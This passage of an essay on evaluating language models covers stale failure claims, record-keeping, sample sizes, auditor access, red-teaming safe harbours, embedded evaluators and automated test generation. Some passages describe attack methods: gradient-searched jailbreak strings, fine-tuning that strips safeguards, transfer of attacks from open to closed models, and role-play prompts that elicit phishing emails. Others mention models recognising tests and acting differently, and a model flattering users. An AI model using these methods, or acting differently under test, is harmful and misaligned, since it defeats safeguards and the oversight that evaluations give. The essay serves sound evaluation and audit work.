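A list of wrong answers becomes less useful as the developer corrects them. An explanation based on training can still suggest where to look for errors in the next model, if the developer trains it in a similar way. The reversal curse has lasted because developers still train models in a similar way, although thinking has reduced it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also bases its explanation on training, and argues that even a well-trained model should make certain errors after pretraining because producing a valid answer is harder than judging whether one is valid.

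McKenzie and colleagues also traced the failures on their tasks to the training objective and data, for example to a preference for memorised phrases over instructions, and most of the trends still reversed on PaLM. If we know what a model learned to do, we may be able to predict which problems will be hard for it, but not how quickly a larger model will overcome them.

Developers also change how they train models and what tools they provide. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code did much better on their tasks. Their explanation predicts this improvement, because a program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the answer is a sensible sentence. But a user who has the tool no longer needs to worry much about the weakness.

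### Old failures described as current ones

A finding can be correct when someone publishes it and mislead people later. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers often cited the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. (Bowman later helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize.)

His main example was a 2017 study by Jia and Liang. They added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. Two years later, a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet in 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen cited the study in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems".

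Bowman also looked at ten papers that analysed existing models, all from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a commonsense test where the newer DeBERTa scored 96 per cent. The two models were similar enough that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both.

He thought reports of failures were especially likely to go out of date unnoticed. When a new model appears, people rerun the tests that earlier models did well on, to show progress, but few recheck the failures. He worried that exaggerating models' weaknesses would make it harder to prepare for more capable ones. It could also make critics less credible, because a company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who dismiss it, even when they are right that it harms people.

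People still make the same mistake. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* describes a study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Stroop test, people name the colour a word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour. A Reddit post said the study showed that "top AI models" completely fail the test, although both models were outdated when the study appeared. TechRadar pointed this out and added, reasonably, that the models' age alone didn't make the findings irrelevant.

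Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether someone designed the test to defeat models like it. The last point applies to University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The exam's creators tried every question on leading models and left out those the models could answer, which partly explains the low early scores. A model will score close to zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong, however much it knows.

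*Frontier Lag* (Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that evaluated language models. It estimates that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

The delay is growing in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a study and the study's publication. The average had reached about a year and a half by the second quarter of 2026, growing by more than three months a year. Randomised trials, which give the best evidence about patients, were furthest behind.

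Slow research can still be good research. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model named in its 40 records was typically about nine months old, but it distinguishes measurements of a past system from claims about what AI can do now. A trial of GPT-4 in a hospital remains evidence about GPT-4 in that hospital, but citing it as evidence about GPT-6 is misleading.

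### A correct observation with the wrong cause

In 2022, a writer known as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same answer repeatedly where the original GPT-3 gave many different ones. Some of the experiments involved asking for random numbers, where variety is easy to check. In a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", janus attributed the repetition to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that rewards answers people are predicted to prefer.

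The original title of Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had given the highest rating. In a correction, janus removed "RLHF" from the title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it appeared in the text. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus was amazed that no reader had challenged the unsupported assumption.

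The outputs and the difference between the two models were still real. But nobody could infer its cause without knowing how OpenAI had trained the models, and the company had been unclear about that. Later experiments gave more reason to doubt the original explanation. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied answers than models trained without it.

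The correction was easy to make because janus had published the observations as well as the theory. If the post had reported only that RLHF makes models repetitive, readers would have had nothing to use once the explanation failed. A good record therefore separates what the model did from the researcher's explanation of it.

### What to write down

Suppose someone wants to test whether McCoy and colleagues' cipher effect persists in a current model. The table shows what a useful record of that test would include.

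| What to record | Example | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | The full identifier, such as gpt-4-0613, and the day of the test | One name can cover several versions |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning off, no tools, a limit of 2,000 tokens | A model that can run code may get every answer right |
| Exact prompts | The instructions, all the coded messages and the scoring rule | Others can rerun the test on the next model |
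| Number of samples | 1,000 probable sentences and 1,000 improbable ones, each tried once | Readers can judge how precise the result is |
| Comparison models | An older version and a model from another company | A general weakness looks different from one model's quirk |
| Result that would refute the claim | A difference in accuracy of less than 5 percentage points | The researcher can't explain away a failed prediction afterwards |

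Salahshoor proposes VERSIO-AI, a longer checklist of 13 items, and wants journals to enforce it. That may be worth the trouble for a medical paper, but for a blog post these six entries would already be a big improvement on a screenshot.

Researchers should also check that their settings took effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that some providers ignored the setting. One DeepSeek model used about 3,500 tokens either way, so the researchers had measured the same configuration twice. Claude Opus 4.7 used six tokens both times, because it did no reasoning even when the setting allowed it.

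Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), results can vary because of how a provider groups requests and runs its servers, and even open-weight models vary slightly between runs. The study lists exact version identifiers for the tested models, but it didn't record how often each model's answers hit the length limit, even though a model that runs out of space can look as if it couldn't do the task.

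### How many samples are enough

Suppose a model fails 3 times in 10. It's tempting to report a failure rate of 30 per cent, but so few samples are compatible with very different rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. If p is the observed rate, n the number of samples and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

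| Failures | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Small samples are particularly misleading when a new model comes out, so checking whether a finding still holds takes enough samples from both models. If the old model failed three times in 10 tries and the new one fails once, the new model's true failure rate could easily be the same or higher, even though the problem may seem mostly fixed. Its interval runs from 2 to 40 per cent. If the old model had failed 300 times in 1,000 tries and the new one 100 times, the intervals would be far apart, at 27 to 33 per cent for the old model and 8 to 12 per cent for the new one.

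The formula assumes the samples are independent. Asking the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero mostly produces the same answer, which reveals little more than asking once. Testing a model on 1,000 different messages gives a much better estimate of how often it fails at ciphers than testing it 1,000 times on one message.

Comparison models may not be independent either. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks asked many models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With thinking disabled, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. chorrocks sensibly didn't count this as four separate failures of reasoning. The models may have learned the answer from the same source, or the product may have sent all four requests to the same place. A model from another company would have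 been a better check.

This small test also shows that a failure can last through several releases. But each model got only one try at the question, so the results can't show how often any of them fails.

### When the model changes or disappears

Even a complete record of an experiment is not enough to repeat it if the developer has withdrawn the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares the dates of biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the models they used. A model can be retired before the paper comes out, in which case nobody can repeat the experiment even on the day of publication. Open-weight models are in a separate category because no company can set a date after which they stop working.

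A developer can also change a model without changing its everyday name. In *Same Name, Moving Target* (October 2026), Zhang criticised a review of language models in mental health care for combining results from different versions of GPT-4. He cites the same prime-number test as Michaelov and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent between two versions. Averaging those scores would misstate the accuracy of both versions.

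In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that the problem was real but pointed out that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical either. They had collected the version and test date wherever the original studies reported them. This is a fair defence, and it shows why those details belong in the first record, since a reviewer three years later can't recover them if the researcher wrote only "GPT-4".

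The date of a test matters even when the record gives the exact model version. During the faults of August 2025, Claude's answers got worse even though its weights hadn't changed, so two careful tests of the same version could have disagreed. Researchers who had noted the day and hour might later have matched their results to Anthropic's account of the faults.

Open-weight models solve much of this problem because anyone can keep a copy and rerun it. They can also partly make up for the loss of a model used in earlier research. In 2023, Trott and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-002 could keep track of a story character's false belief, for example about where an object was. They used only that model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) repeated and extended the study with 41 open-weight models.

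Trott and colleagues had published each person's answers to the same test, so the new researchers could compare the models with people on each item. With 41 models, they could also see how much the result varied from one model to another. They still couldn't check what text-davinci-002 itself had done. Janus's observations and the word-problem scores that Kojima's group got from that model can no longer be checked either, so future readers will have to rely on what those researchers wrote down at the time.

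## What outsiders can still contribute

OpenAI could withdraw text-davinci-002 because it had never released the weights. Developers also decide how much outsiders can see of the models that are still available, and usually they show only the output. That was enough for AI Dungeon players to discover step-by-step arithmetic and for ChatGPT users to notice that GPT-4o had started to flatter them. But it is often not enough to answer questions about safety, and developers prohibit some of the tests that would help.

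### What each kind of access allows

An AI audit is a structured evaluation meant to find a system's risks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that what auditors can find depends on their access to the system, and distinguished the kinds of access listed in the table.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
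| Black-box | The output for any prompt | Test questions, and attacks written by hand or found by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Attacks that use gradients, study of the internals, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, on the auditor's own copy |
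| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

For someone with black-box access, the main obstacle is the number of possible prompts. Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to pick the most promising replacement for each token. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, so a person is unlikely to think of them.

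Outsiders can get some of this benefit without access to the weights of the model they are testing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Prompting can also fail to reveal an ability that training has suppressed. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but it may still have the knowledge to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed the safeguards. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check directly for suppressed abilities.

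Their example of what the internals can add is less convincing. An auditor wants to show that a model doesn't change its answers to suit a user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence, because the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's claim. But a capable model's internal activity will almost certainly reflect what the user has just said, so few models would pass. For the rest, the auditor would still have to find out whether the information affects the answers. Donnelly's group had full access to Qwen3.5-27B and still couldn't predict from its internals when it had recognised a test.

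Information about how a developer built the model may be more useful to an auditor than the weights. If the people who rated the model's answers all came from one country, for instance, the auditor knows which social biases to look for first. The developer's own test results also help, because the auditor can concentrate on what those tests left out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and works with any system design. The paper overstates the reliability of the results by calling them "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. A model may recognise a test and act differently, and a product may behave differently from the same model in the API, as Claude Code did in 2026.

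Even the outputs the public sees may come from a restricted version. According to OpenAI's launch materials, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. An ordinary user therefore can't tell whether Astra refuses a request because it lacks the ability or because OpenAI has restricted it. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning.

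### Permission to look for failures

Developers' terms of service forbid many of the tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies. Jailbreaking a model usually broke the terms, whatever the purpose, and a company could close the account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

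Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection but withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common they are. They admit that their evidence comes only from people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules scared off.

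The legal risk is harder to assess. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Longpre and colleagues thought a developer might use it against someone who got a model to do something unintended, though the legal analysis is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued it, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

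These obstacles affect a fairly small part of exploration. People are unlikely to be sued for testing a model on ciphers or asking it whether to drive to a car wash. The rules matter for research on jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and copied training data, where the public has good reason to want independent checks.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing problems. With a technical safe harbour, it makes all reasonable efforts not to suspend these testers' accounts, and reinstates any it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues didn't want companies to be the sole judges of good faith, but Meta and Anthropic later reserved that power for themselves. A company's promise also can't protect testers from criminal charges.

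Criminals might pose as researchers to gain protection from lawsuits and account suspension. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while it is still in use. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has similarly shared data on its social media users through the University of Michigan. Institutional approval would not have helped the anonymous people who explored GPT-3 through a game, who would have benefited more from an independent appeal against suspension.

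OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour from computer security to "academic model safety research", though it left the scope somewhat unclear. The outside evaluations it arranged in 2026 are by invitation, so they don't protect researchers with ordinary accounts.

### What happens after someone reports a flaw

The safe-harbour proposal also sets out researchers' obligations to the company. They would report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid other people's data and stop if they came across any. At the time, Longpre and colleagues found no settled norms on whether to warn the company before publishing or whether to publish the prompts, and some companies were much more likely to reply than others.

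A waiting period makes sense for ordinary software because the company can usually remove a specific bug, but a flaw in a model is harder to remove. Casper and colleagues warn that training a model on the examples that went wrong may leave the underlying problem in place. If a role-play prompt gets a model to write phishing emails, a useful report would include several versions of the prompt and how often each one worked. After the company announces a fix, the person who found the flaw should try new wordings as well as the old ones. If only the old wordings stop working, the company has probably fixed little beyond the reported examples.

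The report may also need to reach other companies. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so a user who tells only OpenAI may leave Anthropic's customers exposed. But sending the prompt to every developer gives more people a chance to leak it before anyone has fixed the problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. However, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before its release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo says such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in arguing this because it wants to be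 an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the problem supports its argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged the same.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they announced the results on 22 October.

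OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR had obtained better terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. Readers who don't know about a redaction can't allow for it, and may trust the rest of the summary too much.

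On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
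| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than public users get, but less than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages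 and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

The publication terms are better than October's in one respect. OpenAI may still ask for redactions, but Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo also has the right to explain the limits of its work. But according to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He also points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

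Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over what it examines. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is strongest on scope, since a company that chooses the questions can avoid the most embarrassing ones. It is weaker on staff approval, at least for Transluce, because a company has a legitimate reason to screen visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest.

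### Deep access for a few, shallow access for many

Apollo's pilot amounts to two years of work for one person. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, but none of them can see whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect an agent misbehaving inside the company. Six people with logs can investigate that better than any number of users. But users are much more likely than those six to discover that a model flatters someone who has stopped taking medication, because they use it for everyday purposes.

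Developers also benefit from other people's ideas about what to test. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore every productive idea for evaluations. Inviting four organisations increases the number of teams, but they all work on questions agreed with OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to be invited back also has some reason to be tactful. Longpre and colleagues earlier reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's research programmes.

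More people could have deep access to models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors could run their own procedures on a model without copying its weights, or secure rooms on the company's premises. The interface would be hard to secure, because some kinds of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. On-site inspection already happens in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit sites.

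Many researchers need much less than that. Longpre and colleagues list token probabilities and continued access to a fixed version of a model among the things researchers often lack. Companies could offer both to thousands of people without bringing any of them in-house. This would probably help most behavioural research more than another embedded team would, though it wouldn't help anyone investigate what models do inside the company.

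### A model that invents its own tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used a model to do the exploring. A "scientist" model invents tests, and a "subject" model takes them. The same model can fill both roles.

The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it receives a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short computer program. The program contains specific questions, instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. The scientist checks its proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how easily the subject solves the tasks. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards the proposal unless it is interestingly new. The subject tries the surviving tasks several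 times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if the subject consistently fails, and adds the task to the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks. At about $0.10 per task, the run cost $133 if only the new tasks count, or $500 if the discarded proposals count too. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous logic riddle with 17 clues. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't make the change to "cat". Failures like this need further investigation before anyone draws conclusions from them.

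Lu and colleagues asked people recruited online to check the results. They considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged the subject's answers, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic scores at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of right answers that the system passes, FP the number of wrong answers it passes, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. F1 ignores the wrong answers that the system correctly rejects, which matters for a tool meant to find failures. If the system passes 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and rejects 8 right ones, F1 is 0.86. It stays at 0.86 whether the system also rejects 12 wrong answers, missing 18 of 30 failures, or rejects 192, missing 18 of 210. Lu and colleagues also report a slight bias towards passing wrong answers. Agreement fell on the tasks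 that people rated very difficult, although the people may have made mistakes on those too.

One success that Lu and colleagues report seems to come from a faulty question. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front and side views. The front view is a square with sides of 4 units, topped by a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units. The side view is only 5 units tall, including the triangle, so no solid fits both views if the question is read literally. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o also wrote the question, and the system uses it to judge open-ended tasks, so the same weakness could affect every stage.

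Using a different scientist reduces this problem. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 tested GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many. One was about a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Different models may still share blind spots, as they may have on the car-wash question.

### Whether automated explorers replace people

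Lu and colleagues recommend using their system alongside existing tests, and say people are still useful for picking out the most surprising results. Their figures are for models from 2024. A stronger scientist model would presumably ask better questions, but a stronger subject model also makes more mistakes that are hard to recognise.

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, searches for bad behaviour. A person writes a short instruction, an "auditor" model turns it into a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, the auditor had to invent its own way to disguise a harmful request. The judge gave 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the test covered only disguises that Sonnet 4.6 came up with.

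Invented scenarios can also look artificial, which gives a model clues that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reduces this problem for programming by running the model inside software that customers use, such as Claude Code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each test with a real programming session that someone had published. An outsider who publishes an ordinary session with a model may therefore provide test material that is hard for an automated auditor to invent, even if the session contains no failure.

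Automation also depends on someone choosing what to vary. Lu and colleagues tested only single questions and answers in text, so they could not have found Claude Code's deletion bug, which appeared only after an hour's break. A program could easily test for such a bug, but only once somebody suspected that breaks mattered.

As of the summer of 2026, people were still better than AI agents at interpreting complicated results. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they rated the agents' judgement and reliability in their report as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

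Developers can run automated tests earlier and more cheaply than outsiders, so outsiders will rarely test more. But Lu and colleagues have released their code, and at ten cents a task, a hobbyist who knows a subject well can have a model draft several hundred tests in it, then spend their time checking whether the strange results are real.
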